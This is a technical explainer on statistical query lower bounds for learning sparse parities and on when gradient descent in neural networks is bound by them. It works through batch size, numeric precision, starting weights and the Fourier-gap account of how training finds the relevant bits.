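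| Tolerance τ | Examples per query (about 1/τ²) | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 752,876 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 7,529 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 76 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 1 |

In each of the first three rows, the number of queries times the number of examples per query is about 75 million, which is the number of subsets. A learner can make fewer queries if each answer is more precise, but it must still compute about n^k terms in total. Going from k = 5 to k = 6 raises the minimum number of queries at τ = 0.01 from 7,529 to 119,206.

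Other lower bounds in this model have the same either-or form. For example, *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) shows that learning intersections of k quadratic threshold functions in d dimensions requires either a tolerance of at most d^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

### Random targets and honest errors

The proof works for a random S, not only for the worst one. The chance that at least one of t queries has a coefficient above τ at S is then at most t/(τ²·C(n,k)). For n = 100, k = 5 and τ = 0.01, a learner that makes 1,000 queries has at most a 13% chance of getting any useful answer. The same limit applies to a learner that picks its queries at random, because it holds for every sequence of queries.

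Kearns's original proof also uses a random target, and shows that for a random parity on n bits, the variance of a query's true answer is at most 1/2^(n+2). In the corresponding calculation for sparse parities, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so the average square over all subsets of size k is at most 1/C(n,k). For n = 100 and k = 5, the typical coefficient is at most 0.000115, about 87 times smaller than a tolerance of 0.01.

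The errors in a real batch are random, so an oracle that chooses its errors to mislead the learner may seem unfair. Yang considered an honest oracle, which draws a fresh batch for each query and returns that batch's exact average. Reyzin recounts that a learner with this oracle still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension. For n = 100 and k = 5, that is tens of millions of examples if the constant is near 1.

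According to the formula in the previous section, a learner that tests every subset can identify S from about 180 clean examples. It reuses the same examples for every subset, whereas Yang's learner draws new ones each time. Reusing examples reduces the amount of data needed but not the computation, because the first learner still has to compute 75 million averages.

### Clean labels make no difference

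The lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP. The learner can do unlimited computation between queries and still fail, because the answers contain too little information about S. The conjecture in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* is much broader, covering every algorithm that works from noisy examples, but nobody has proved it.

The bound also holds without noise, even though Gaussian elimination then finds S quickly. Elimination has to add particular strings together, but a statistical query can't refer to a particular string.

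Blum, Kalai and Wasserman proved that letting each query involve up to order log n random examples at once doesn't enlarge the set of classes on which a learner can beat guessing. With such a query, a learner could find out, for example, how often two examples have the same label and an even number of 1s in common.

Much larger groups do help. With groups of n + 10 clean examples, a learner could query the average value of s_i that elimination produces, where s_i is 1 if position i is in S. Elimination succeeds on more than 99.9% of such groups, so n of these queries with a tolerance of ¼ would reveal S. With noisy labels, the queries would no longer reveal S, because elimination combines the errors in too many labels.

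Few known learning methods fall outside the statistical query model. Reyzin lists statistical query versions of support vector machines, principal component analysis, k-means clustering, Markov chain Monte Carlo and many others. The exceptions are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing (sorting examples into groups, as the block method does). Whether training by gradient descent is a statistical query method depends on the batch size and numerical precision, as Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*.

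The bound helps explain why other problems, such as learning decision trees, remain unsolved. A decision tree classifies a string by checking one bit after another, and a tree with n − 1 checks can compute the parity of any log₂ n bits. For n = 1,024, that means 1,023 checks for the parity of any ten bits, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. Learning trees of this size is therefore at least as hard as learning these parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues concluded that no efficient statistical query method can learn to predict a decision tree's output even slightly better than guessing, and that no simple change to the existing methods would fix this.

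### A noisy problem that needs individual examples

Statistical query methods tolerate noise, and Kearns asked whether, conversely, every class learnable from noisy examples has a statistical query method. Parity didn't settle the question, because no one knew an efficient way to learn it with noise.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries, at least for constant noise rates. It consists of the parities that depend only on the first r bits, where r is about log n · log log n and the learner knows that the other bits are irrelevant. There are 2^r such parities, or about n^(log log n), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Because they are all uncorrelated, no efficient statistical query method can learn them. But the block method described in the previous section takes only 2^(O(r/log r))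 steps on the first r bits, which is polynomial in n for this r.

For n = 65,536, with logarithms to base 2, r is 16 × 4 = 64. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, parities on 64 bits, so at τ = 0.01 a statistical query learner would need at least 1.8 × 10¹⁵ queries. The block method can cover the 64 bits with three blocks of 22, which takes about 12.6 million examples per run. Each final label is the sum of four original labels, so at η = 0.1 its correlation with the true value is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. About 165 runs for each of the 64 positions are enough to find the whole parity with 99% probability, which takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ examples in total.

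The block method gains its advantage by matching individual strings and adding them together. But as the noise rate η approaches ½, its running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1−2η), which Kearns's definition of efficient learning with noise does not allow. Jackson pointed out in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* that the separation therefore applies only to constant noise rates.

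For parities on all n bits, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) contrasts the same method, which takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, with statistical query learning, which needs 2^(Ω(n)) queries unless the tolerance is exponentially small. For sparse parities, the known advantage of individual examples is smaller. With the matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 that OpenAI proved in late 2026, the fastest known methods take about n^(0.75k) steps, compared with the n^k needed with averages. They take fewer steps because they multiply entries from several examples together, which a query about single examples can't do.

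### Fixed sets, small problems and large models

The bound applies to a random S, or to the worst S for a given learner. It can't show that one particular parity is hard, because an algorithm that always returns that parity learns it without making any queries, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. But if a learner treats all positions alike, it does equally well on every S of size k, so the bound for a random S applies to each of them.

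This symmetry argument is useless when S contains all n positions, since there is only one such set. Networks still have trouble learning the full parity in practice, so Shoshani and Shamir use a different method to prove hardness for fixed parities, for one kind of network and one version of gradient descent.

The bound is weak for the small problems in many experiments. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 subsets, so at τ = 0.01 the minimum is one query. With k = 4 it is ten. The bound becomes restrictive as n and k grow, or when batches are small. With 100 examples per query, the minimum for n = 40 and k = 4 is 914 queries.

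The bound also doesn't set a minimum model size. When Boix-Adserà applies such results to neural networks, each weight counts as one query per training step, so a network with 40,000 weights makes far more than 7,529 queries in its first step, though they aren't guaranteed to be useful. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) therefore treats the bound as a trade-off between the amount of data, network width, training time and probability of success.

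*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network with 2^(Θ(k)) units can learn sparse parity, so the number of units doesn't have to grow with n. The training method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and needs about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. That number of examples is consistent with a bound of n^k steps because each unit has a weight for every input bit, so every example contributes to at least n averages.

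## Is gradient descent bound by that limit?

A gradient is an average over a batch of examples, so gradient descent resembles a statistical query method. Theorists have proved that some kinds of training are bound by the same limit as those methods, and so need about n^k steps of computation to learn a sparse parity, whatever the network. Other kinds are not bound by it, because a gradient averaged over few examples and stored precisely can reveal individual examples.

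### How little a gradient reveals about the hidden set

Take a network with output f(x), labels written as ±1 and the squared error ½(f(x) − y)². For a single weight w_j, the gradient is the average of

f(x)·f_j(x) − y·f_j(x),

where f_j(x) is the rate at which the output changes with w_j. This is a statistical query, already split into a part without the label and a part with it. The target affects only the second part, whose average is, apart from its sign, the Fourier coefficient of f_j at S. Label noise multiplies that part by 1−2η.

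Since the squares of a function's Fourier coefficients add up to its average square, f_j can't correlate strongly with many parities. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) applies this to the whole gradient. Let G² be the average squared length of the vector of all the f_j. If the target is a random member of a set of H uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/H. For sparse parities, H is C(n,k). The gradient for one target therefore typically differs from the average over all targets by at most G/8,677 at n = 100 and k = 5, and by at most G/302 at n = 40 and k = 4. The bound holds for any architecture, and for common classification losses as well as the squared error.

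Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities that were not sparse, since each bit had an even chance of being relevant. The networks had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at about n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ candidate parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768.

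A small signal in the gradient can still be detected if no error hides it. To prove that gradient descent fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore have to assume that the learner receives each gradient with some arbitrary error, which can be much smaller than a computer's rounding error. In practice, the largest error usually comes from sampling. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples gives an error of roughly G/√B, so at n = 100 and k = 5 the batch would need about 75 million examples to make the error as small as the signal.

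Unlike noise from an outside source, sampling error comes from the particular strings and labels in the sample, and about n clean examples are enough to determine S by Gaussian elimination. Whether the statistical query limit applies to gradient descent depends on whether training can use the information in those strings and labels.

### Training one weight at a time

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove a limit for a restricted form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual name for gradient descent on small random batches. Their version changes one weight per step. It draws B new examples, computes the gradient for that weight on each of them, rounds each value to b bits and moves the weight by the average. The strings are uniformly random and the labels are clean. Suppose that after T steps, whichever set S is the target, the method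 has an error rate of at most 25% with probability at least 5/6. Then the total number of examples satisfies

TB = Ω(√C(n,k) / 2^b),

which means that it is at least a constant times the expression in brackets.

For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this expression is about 2 billion at 8 bits, 7.8 million at 16 bits and 119 at 32 bits. The bound has to weaken as b grows, because a gradient with n + 1 bits could encode an entire example and its label. For fixed b and k, the bound grows as n^(k/2), compared with n^k for the computation a statistical query learner needs.

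This bound applies when each example updates only one weight. Ordinary training is outside it because each example updates every weight, which gives b bits per weight instead of b bits in total. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) also proves that SGD fails on large classes of uncorrelated functions if each step changes few enough weights, but shows that it can succeed when every weight may change.

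### A network that copies its training data

Abbe and Sandon's *On the universality of deep learning* shows that SGD on one example at a time can learn any problem that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. The proof constructs a network of polynomial size with suitable starting weights, and the construction doesn't depend on the target function. The trained network matches the algorithm's accuracy, apart from a gap that vanishes as n grows. Because Gaussian elimination learns parities from clean examples, SGD can too, whatever the size of S.

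Such a network must store what it sees, and its only memory is its weights. Abbe and colleagues use a simple device that shows how a gradient step can write to them. Let the labels be 0 and 1, and let the output be

f(x) = 1 − (w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n),

with all the weights starting at 0. The output is then 1 for every string. If the first example has label 1, the error is zero and nothing changes. If it has label 0, the gradient of the squared error for w_i is −x_i, so a step of size 1 sets w_i to x_i. After a step on the string 010110 with label 0, the six weights are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The network has copied the string.

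The full construction reserves new weights for each step and counts the steps. Another part of the network is a circuit that runs an ordinary algorithm on the stored values. Gradient descent would normally change the circuit's weights too, so the construction keeps the circuit's units on flat parts of their nonlinear functions, where the derivative is zero and the weights get no update.

For parity, the strings with label 0 are enough to identify S. In each one, the relevant bits add up to 0 modulo 2, and n − 1 independent equations like this leave only one nonempty candidate for S. With n = 100, about 200 examples would provide enough equations on average. The circuit could then do the elimination and compute the parity of any new string.

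Abbe and Sandon's construction still works when every weight is off by up to 1/(n²t) at each of t steps, which is 10⁻⁷ for n = 100 and t = 1,000. A statistical query learner with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ would need at least 10¹⁶ queries to learn an arbitrary parity on 100 bits. The network has to be large, because Raz's limit on memory also applies to weights. About n² weights are enough, but a network with far fewer than n²/log n weights of moderate precision can't learn arbitrary parities from polynomially many examples.

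### Batch size and rounding

Averaging over large batches removes this ability if the gradients are also noisy. Abbe and Sandon add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight at every step. For sparse parities, they prove that the error rate on new strings is at least

½ − (J/σ)·(1/B + 1/C(n,k))^(1/4),

where J is the total length of the gradients over the whole of training when the labels are random. With B = 1 the bracket is greater than 1, and the bound rules out nothing of interest. With very large batches, only the term 1/C(n,k) remains. If k grows with n, this term shrinks faster than any polynomial, while J/σ grows at most polynomially in any efficient training run, so training fails. If k is constant, training can succeed. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, note that the network can then simply include every one of the C(n,k) parities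 in its first layer.

Abbe and colleagues found that whether gradient descent is bound by that limit depends on the batch size relative to the rounding error. In their model, the computer clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages over B new examples and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most ¾ρ.

If Bρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can learn anything that any method can learn from examples, with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps and examples. This is because changing one example can change the average by about 1/B, and the rounding is fine enough to preserve that change. Suppose B = 1,000 and a query measures the fraction of the batch that begins with 0110. The true answer is a multiple of 0.001, so an answer that is off by less than 0.0005 gives the exact count. If exactly one string begins that way, further queries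 on the same batch reveal its remaining bits and its label. If several do, the method lengthens the prefix by one bit, chosen in proportion to the counts, and tries again on a new batch. For uniform strings and B = 1,000, it typically extracts an example after about ten batches. An algorithm such as Gaussian elimination can then use the extracted examples. The threshold is 1/8 because a query needs an error below 1/(2B), and encoding queries as gradients requires the error to be four times smaller.

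SGD is no stronger than a statistical query learner if Bρ² is well above log n and the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial in n. The sampling error, about 1/√B, is then much smaller than the rounding error. An oracle that returns only the true averages, to within ρ/8, could produce the same rounded gradients, so they contain no usable information about individual examples. Training a network with p weights for T steps amounts to Tp queries, so the lower bound for sparse parities applies.

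The question is open for batch sizes between the two thresholds. With ρ = 0.001, the first result covers batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the second starts to apply only at several million or more. At any batch size, though, SGD on a suitable network can do at least as much as a statistical query learner.

### Where ordinary training falls

To compare these thresholds with real number formats, we assume that single-example gradients can be as large as 1 and that ρ is the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1. The last column of the table uses Hoeffding's inequality for a network with 40,000 weights, 100,000 training steps and a 1% chance of failure. A sharper proof might lower the figures in that column.

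| Format of the averaged gradient | ρ | Can imitate any learner if B is below | No stronger than statistical queries if B is above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 2⁻²⁴ | 2.1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit float (float16) | 2⁻¹¹ | 256 | 15 billion |
| 16-bit float (bfloat16) | 2⁻⁸ | 32 | 230 million |
| 8-bit float (E4M3) | 2⁻⁴ | 2 | 900,000 |

A batch of 256 in 32-bit arithmetic is far below the first threshold. In bfloat16, a common format for training large models, batches of 256 and one million both fall in the open range. The proof that SGD is only a statistical query method doesn't apply to any of these cases.

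The result depends on how the computer adds up the batch. Hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers but accumulates their sum in 32 bits. If the average also stays in 32 bits, the first row of the table applies, and Bρ would be only about 0.005 even if the rounding errors of all 255 additions in a batch of 256 had the same sign. If the computer instead rounds the average to bfloat16, the third row applies.

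The limit also depends on the scale of the gradients. If no example's gradient exceeded 0.001 and the spacing stayed fixed, the effective ρ would be a thousand times larger, and the limit for 32-bit numbers would drop from 2.1 million examples to about 2,100. Floating-point formats largely avoid this because their spacing shrinks along with the numbers. For averages near 0.01, the spacing in bfloat16 is about 0.00006, compared with 0.004 just below 1. The table therefore understates the precision when the averages are small.

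### Random starting weights

Being below the first threshold is not enough for an ordinary network to learn parity, because the network must also start with weights that encode a learning algorithm. Abbe and colleagues say that their constructions look nothing like current deep learning. Random starting weights contain no circuit for Gaussian elimination and no mechanism for storing each example separately.

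Abbe and Sandon trained a standard network on images made of 13 × 13 squares, with each square black or white at random. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and trained on 1,000 images for up to 80 passes. It learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need only about 170 images, so the failure was not due to a lack of data.

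Abbe and Sandon conjecture that a limit holds without added noise when the starting weights are random. If the average squared correlation between the target and the untrained network's output shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in n, they expect SGD not to learn the target in polynomially many steps. If proved, the conjecture would cover many ordinary networks that the batch-size thresholds leave out. For constant k, the correlation may shrink only polynomially, so the conjecture doesn't rule out learning a parity of three or four bits.

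Shoshani and Shamir proved a limit of this kind for any single parity with enough relevant bits, including the parity of all n bits. They study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They start from Gaussian weights and train the network to increase the correlation between its output and the target. Each step uses the exact gradient over all strings, then adds Gaussian noise to every weight.

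The gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on which strings make its weighted sum positive. Shoshani and Shamir therefore study the function that is 1 for those strings and 0 for the rest. If the unit has Gaussian weights and no bias term, the function's squared Fourier coefficient at S averages less than 6e^(−k/4), which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 100. They prove a similar bound for units with a bias. The gradients are so small that the added noise dominates, and the weights change almost at random.

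The theorem requires k to be at least 72 times the larger of ln(6Mnσ) and ln(5Mnσ²(T + 1)), where M is the number of hidden units and σ is the standard deviation of both the starting weights and the noise. With n = 2,000, M = 1,000, σ = 0.01 and T = 100,000, the parity must have at least 1,327 relevant bits. The correlation with the target then almost certainly stays below about 10⁻³². The theorem doesn't apply to parities of three or four bits, and its constants are too large to explain why the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stalled at 30 bits.

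The choice of starting weights can reverse the result. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that two-layer ReLU networks can learn parities of very many bits in polynomially many steps if their weights start close to +1 or −1. With Gaussian starting weights and a little noise in the gradients, the networks fail on parities of almost all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir describe a related difference in the Fourier coefficients. If all of a unit's weights have the same size, a majority vote of the bits, some possibly reversed, decides which strings activate it. That vote's correlation with the parity of all n bits can be as large as about 1/√n, instead of exponentially small.

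### Several passes over the same examples

The thresholds above assume new examples at every step, but in practice most training reuses a fixed set. Abbe and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which every step uses all m training examples. If ρ is less than 1/(8m), gradient descent on a suitable network can again imitate any method that learns from m examples. It extracts the whole training set in about mn steps. For 30,000 training examples, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, 18 bits of precision are enough.

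If each batch is new, the precision has to match only the batch size, so training can use any number of examples over time. The precision has to match the total number of examples if they come from a fixed set.

Reusing examples also makes it much harder to prove that gradient descent is only a statistical query method. When the examples are new, each query is independent of them, and a factor logarithmic in T and p is enough to cover the chance of an unusual batch. With reused examples, the current weights already depend on the data, so later queries could be tuned to quirks of those examples. The proof must then cover every sequence of answers the network might have received, which requires mρ² to exceed a constant times Tp·log(1/ρ), plus a small term for the chance of failure. For 40,000 weights, 100,000 steps and bfloat16, that is more than 10¹⁵ examples, even if the constant is 1.

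The positive result again depends on specially built starting weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks benefit from reuse. It also doesn't cover the usual practice of drawing small batches from a fixed training set. Abbe and colleagues expect similar results to hold there but give no proof.

### Clean labels and noisy labels

Noise in the gradient and noise in the labels have very different effects. Abbe and Sandon point out that exponentially small noise in the gradient is enough to stop gradient descent that uses exact averages from learning dense parities. Label noise at a similarly tiny rate would almost never flip a label, so Gaussian elimination would still work.

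With clean labels, the n^k limit comes from the training method. At n = 1,000 and k = 10, Gaussian elimination takes on the order of 10⁹ steps, while a method that uses only averages needs about 10²³. So if a network fails on this problem despite having enough clean data, the cause is how it was trained.

With a constant rate of label noise, elimination no longer works, and the conjectured limit applies to every algorithm. The universality result doesn't offer a way around the limit, because a network that imitates another algorithm still needs that algorithm's running time. A network trained in the ordinary way may therefore fail on the noisy problem and still do as well as any known method. An experimenter can test whether gradient descent itself is the obstacle by comparing it with elimination on clean data, or by using noisy problems small enough to solve by testing every subset.

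## How does gradient descent find the hidden bits?

Ordinary neural networks learn sparse parities when n and k are small, even though their random starting weights don't favour rules with few relevant bits. They succeed because the average gradient is slightly larger for weights on the relevant bits than for weights on the other bits. Training accumulates this difference step by step, long before accuracy rises above chance.

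### Networks that learned sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, using noise-free labels and new examples at every step. Their fifteen main designs included MLPs with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with sine-shaped or zigzag activation functions, and PolyNets, which multiply k weighted sums of the input bits. They combined each design with three kinds of random starting weights, three measures of error and eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination had at least one step size, out of four tried, at which at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps.

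Five successes in 25 trials is a lenient standard, especially with a choice of four step sizes. But each success shows that training found the parity, because guessing can't produce a perfect score on 8,192 strings.

Two designs were less reliable and passed only with batches of at least 16. One was an MLP with k hidden units, the fewest that can represent a k-bit parity. The other was a transformer, which also needed Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. With plain SGD, the transformer learned only a few of the smallest problems.

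The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The networks had no information that k was small, and 30 positions have about a billion subsets of all sizes, yet training took at most 100,000 steps. In nearly every design, accuracy stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose quickly. The exceptions were MLPs with 100 or 1,000 units that raise their weighted sums to the power k, whose error fell steadily from the start.

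The networks also learned from noisy labels. For n = 50 and k = 3, Barak and colleagues trained an MLP with 100 hidden units on labels with up to 49% flipped, and its accuracy on clean labels showed that it still learned the parity. Some noisy runs did not settle at 100%, because the step size stayed constant. These results make it very unlikely that the networks use some form of Gaussian elimination, which would need about 50 clean labels. At η = 0.49, a set of 50 labels is entirely clean about once in 4 × 10¹⁴ draws.

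### Evidence against random search

The timing of successful runs suggests that gradient descent does not try subsets at random until one fits. Random search would also produce a long stretch at chance accuracy followed by sudden success. But if each attempt had the same probability of success, about 67,000 out of a million runs would finish within the first tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues carried out a million runs and saw no successes near the start.

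They also trained networks several times from the same starting weights, using different random batches each time. Learning times were similar among runs that shared starting weights but differed between sets of starting weights, so they depended much more on the starting weights than on the examples. A search driven by the randomness of the batches would show the opposite pattern.

If each hidden unit searched randomly and independently, a network with a thousand times as many units would finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the number of units from 1 to 3 million, with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The learning time levelled off as the networks grew. The main benefit of extra units was that fewer runs took unusually long.

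The number of steps grew faster at larger n than the power law from small problems predicted, whereas random search over subsets of size k would keep the same exponent. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights move too far before training has used enough examples to identify S, so later batches measure a different gradient. The faster growth limits their claim that gradient descent works near the n^k limit, because the evidence comes from small problems and doesn't extend to large ones when the step size is constant.

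### The gradient on a single unit

Barak and colleagues explain the successes with a calculation for one ReLU unit. Suppose that n is odd, all the weights start at 1 and training tries to increase the correlation between the unit's output and the label. The unit is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive, when the string has more +1s than −1s. Let a(x) be 1 for those strings and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent then changes the weight w_i in proportion to the average of

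y·x_i·a(x).

The label y is the product of the bits in S, and x_i² = 1. Multiplying y by x_i therefore removes x_i from the product if i is in S, leaving the parity of the other k−1 relevant bits, and otherwise adds it, giving a parity of k+1 bits. The gradient on a relevant bit is thus the correlation of a(x) with a parity of k−1 bits, which is a Fourier coefficient of order k−1. For an irrelevant bit, the gradient is a coefficient of order k+1.

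The function a(x) is half the majority vote of the bits, plus a constant. When k is even and small compared with n, the majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of k−1 bits than with parities of k+1 bits, so the gradient is larger on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call the difference the Fourier gap.

For example, let n = 5 and S = {1, 2}. The unit is active for 16 of the 32 strings.

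| Bit | y·x_i equals | Active strings where this is +1 | Active strings where this is −1 | Average over all 32 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (relevant) | x₂ | 11 | 5 | 0.1875 |
| 2 (relevant) | x₁ | 11 | 5 | 0.1875 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | x₁x₂x₃ | 7 | 9 | −0.0625 |

Bits 4 and 5 give the same average as bit 3. The relevant bits stand out because an active string has mostly +1s, so any single bit is usually +1, while the product of three bits is much less predictable. This works without knowing S, because multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves the other relevant one.

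### How many examples reveal the gap

For k = 2, the gradient on a relevant bit is n−2 times as large as on an irrelevant one. At n = 51, the two gradients are about 0.056 and 0.001 in size. A learner can identify the relevant bits by averaging the gradient over a batch and picking the bits where its size exceeds the midpoint between these two values. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 24,000 examples are enough to classify all 51 bits correctly with 99% probability.

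For k = 4, the sizes are about 0.0011 and 0.00007, and the same calculation gives 64 million examples. In general, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the gap, so it is of order n^(k−1).

Testing every subset takes far fewer examples than estimating the gradient, about 94 for k = 2 and 136 for k = 4. It also takes less computation. At k = 4, the search adds up about 34 million terms across 249,900 subsets, while the unit adds up about 3.3 billion, 51 for each of 64 million examples. The statistical query bound allows this trade-off between computing many rough averages, as the search does, and a few very precise ones, as the gradient does.

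Label noise shrinks the gap by the usual factor of 1−2η, so at η = 0.49 the unit needs 2,500 times as many examples.

The calculation fails for odd k because the majority vote has no correlation with a parity of an even number of bits, so both gradients are exactly zero. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum breaks the symmetry that makes them zero. Barak and colleagues found that some of their designs failed for odd k without a bias.

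If the starting weights are randomly +1 or −1, only the signs of the gradients change, and the gap stays the same. There is no such formula for uniform or Gaussian starting weights, so Barak and colleagues computed the exact gradients over all strings of 15 bits. They found that a fair share of random units had gaps about as large as the majority vote's. This is evidence, but not proof, that the explanation holds for ordinary networks.

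### From one unit to a working network

A single ReLU unit can't compute a parity, so the network has to combine several units that have found S. Barak and colleagues prove that an MLP can do this when k is even and n is large enough. They assume that the weights start at +1 or −1 and that the first batch has about n^k examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

In the first step, the method replaces the starting weights with a multiple of the gradient. A unit is useful if all its starting weights on S had the right sign and its bias has one of k suitable values. Its new weights are nearly equal on S and close to zero elsewhere, so the weighted sum encodes how many relevant bits are −1. Together, k useful units with evenly spaced biases can turn this count into a parity. To contain all k by chance, the network needs about k·2^k times a logarithm hidden units, and this number doesn't depend on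 n. For k = 4 and a target error measure of 0.1, it is about 370.

After the first step, training changes only the output weights. Finding the best output weights is a convex problem, so there are no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck. The first step therefore has to find the hidden bits on its own, which requires a huge batch. The experiments succeeded even with one example per batch, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

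Layers can find S together. In another experiment, Barak and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers whose units square their weighted sums. Such a network can represent a four-bit parity as a parity of two two-bit parities. If the first layer trained alone, its average gradient would be zero, because a squared sum contains only products of two bits. When the layers trained together, all ten runs for each problem with n up to 30 and k up to 4 reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps.

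### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

Barak and colleagues derive exactly how the weights of a simplified PolyNet change throughout training. This network divides the input into k blocks, each containing exactly one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums. With exact gradients, the weights on irrelevant bits never change, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights.

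With k = 3, three blocks of 100 bits, and every weight starting at 1, the three relevant weights stay equal, so their common value v grows at the rate v². This gives v = 1/(1−t), where t is the fraction of the total training time that has elapsed. In each block, the 99 irrelevant bits add noise with a typical size of about 10, so the sign of the sum is only weakly correlated with the relevant bit until v is about 10.

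| Share of training time | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 33 | 99.9% |

The relevant weights have quadrupled while accuracy is still 51.5%. For k ≥ 3, the share of time the network spends near chance accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

This model makes training look smoother than it is, because real batches also move the irrelevant weights. In an ordinary network, each weight's movement combines a steady drift, which grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a random walk, which grows only as the square root of that number. For the single unit with n = 51, if the gradient stays as it was at the start, the drift on a relevant weight equals its typical random movement after about 160 examples for k = 2 and about 380,000 for k = 4.

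Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while accuracy was flat, and faster than random movement could explain. Accuracy began to improve once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. For a single sine unit, the Fourier gap also grew during training, which their theory doesn't predict.

### Reaching the n^k limit with the signs of the gradients

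The theorem for MLPs requires about n^(k+1) examples in total, because training the output layer takes about n more steps, each on a large batch. Kou and colleagues need far fewer examples because they change both the units and the update rule.

Each hidden unit raises the weighted sum of its inputs to the power k. The derivative of this function contains products of at most k−1 different bits. Multiplying the label by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of k+1 bits, which can't correlate with this derivative, so the average gradient on that bit's weight is exactly zero. For a relevant bit, the size of the average gradient is k! times the product of the unit's other k−1 relevant weights.

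Because that product changes as the weights move, some units would learn much faster than others under ordinary gradient descent. Kou and colleagues treat gradients below a threshold as zero and use only the sign of the rest, so that every weight that moves does so by the same amount. The batch needs only about n^(k−1) examples for the threshold to separate the relevant bits from the sampling error.

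Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, then removes the irrelevant weights. In the units whose output weight has the right sign, the gradient keeps the relevant weights from shrinking. Since the decay is exponential, a number of steps of order log n is enough. The surviving units can compute the parity from powers of sums. For k = 2, for example,

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

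For n = 100 and k = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples required falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁶. The total computation then matches the statistical query bound up to logarithmic factors.

The result shows that gradient-based training can reach the limit, but the network's designer must know k to choose the units, an advantage that ordinary networks lack. The theorem also assumes clean labels and fixed output weights. The update rule is closer to practice, since earlier work cited by Kou and colleagues found that sign-based SGD behaves much like Adam when the steps are small.

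### Data, width, time and luck

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* puts its trade-off between these four resources into a formula. Consider a network with r weights that trains for T steps, with an error of up to τ in each gradient. If the errors are as unhelpful as possible and

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½·C(n,k),

then for at least one parity, the weights contain no information about S after T steps, with probability at least 1−δ. For n = 100 and k = 5, a network with 1,000 weights, ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1 has at most a 2.7% chance of learning anything about that parity. More weights, more steps or more examples would raise this limit, and so would repeated attempts.

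A wide network can learn from fewer examples if its hidden units start with few nonzero weights. Suppose each unit starts with s weights equal to 1 and the rest at 0. If those s positions include all of S, the unit behaves as though the strings had only s bits, and it can find S from about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 21, this reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 100. But only one unit in 655 includes all of S, so the network needs hundreds of units to have a good chance of containing one that does.

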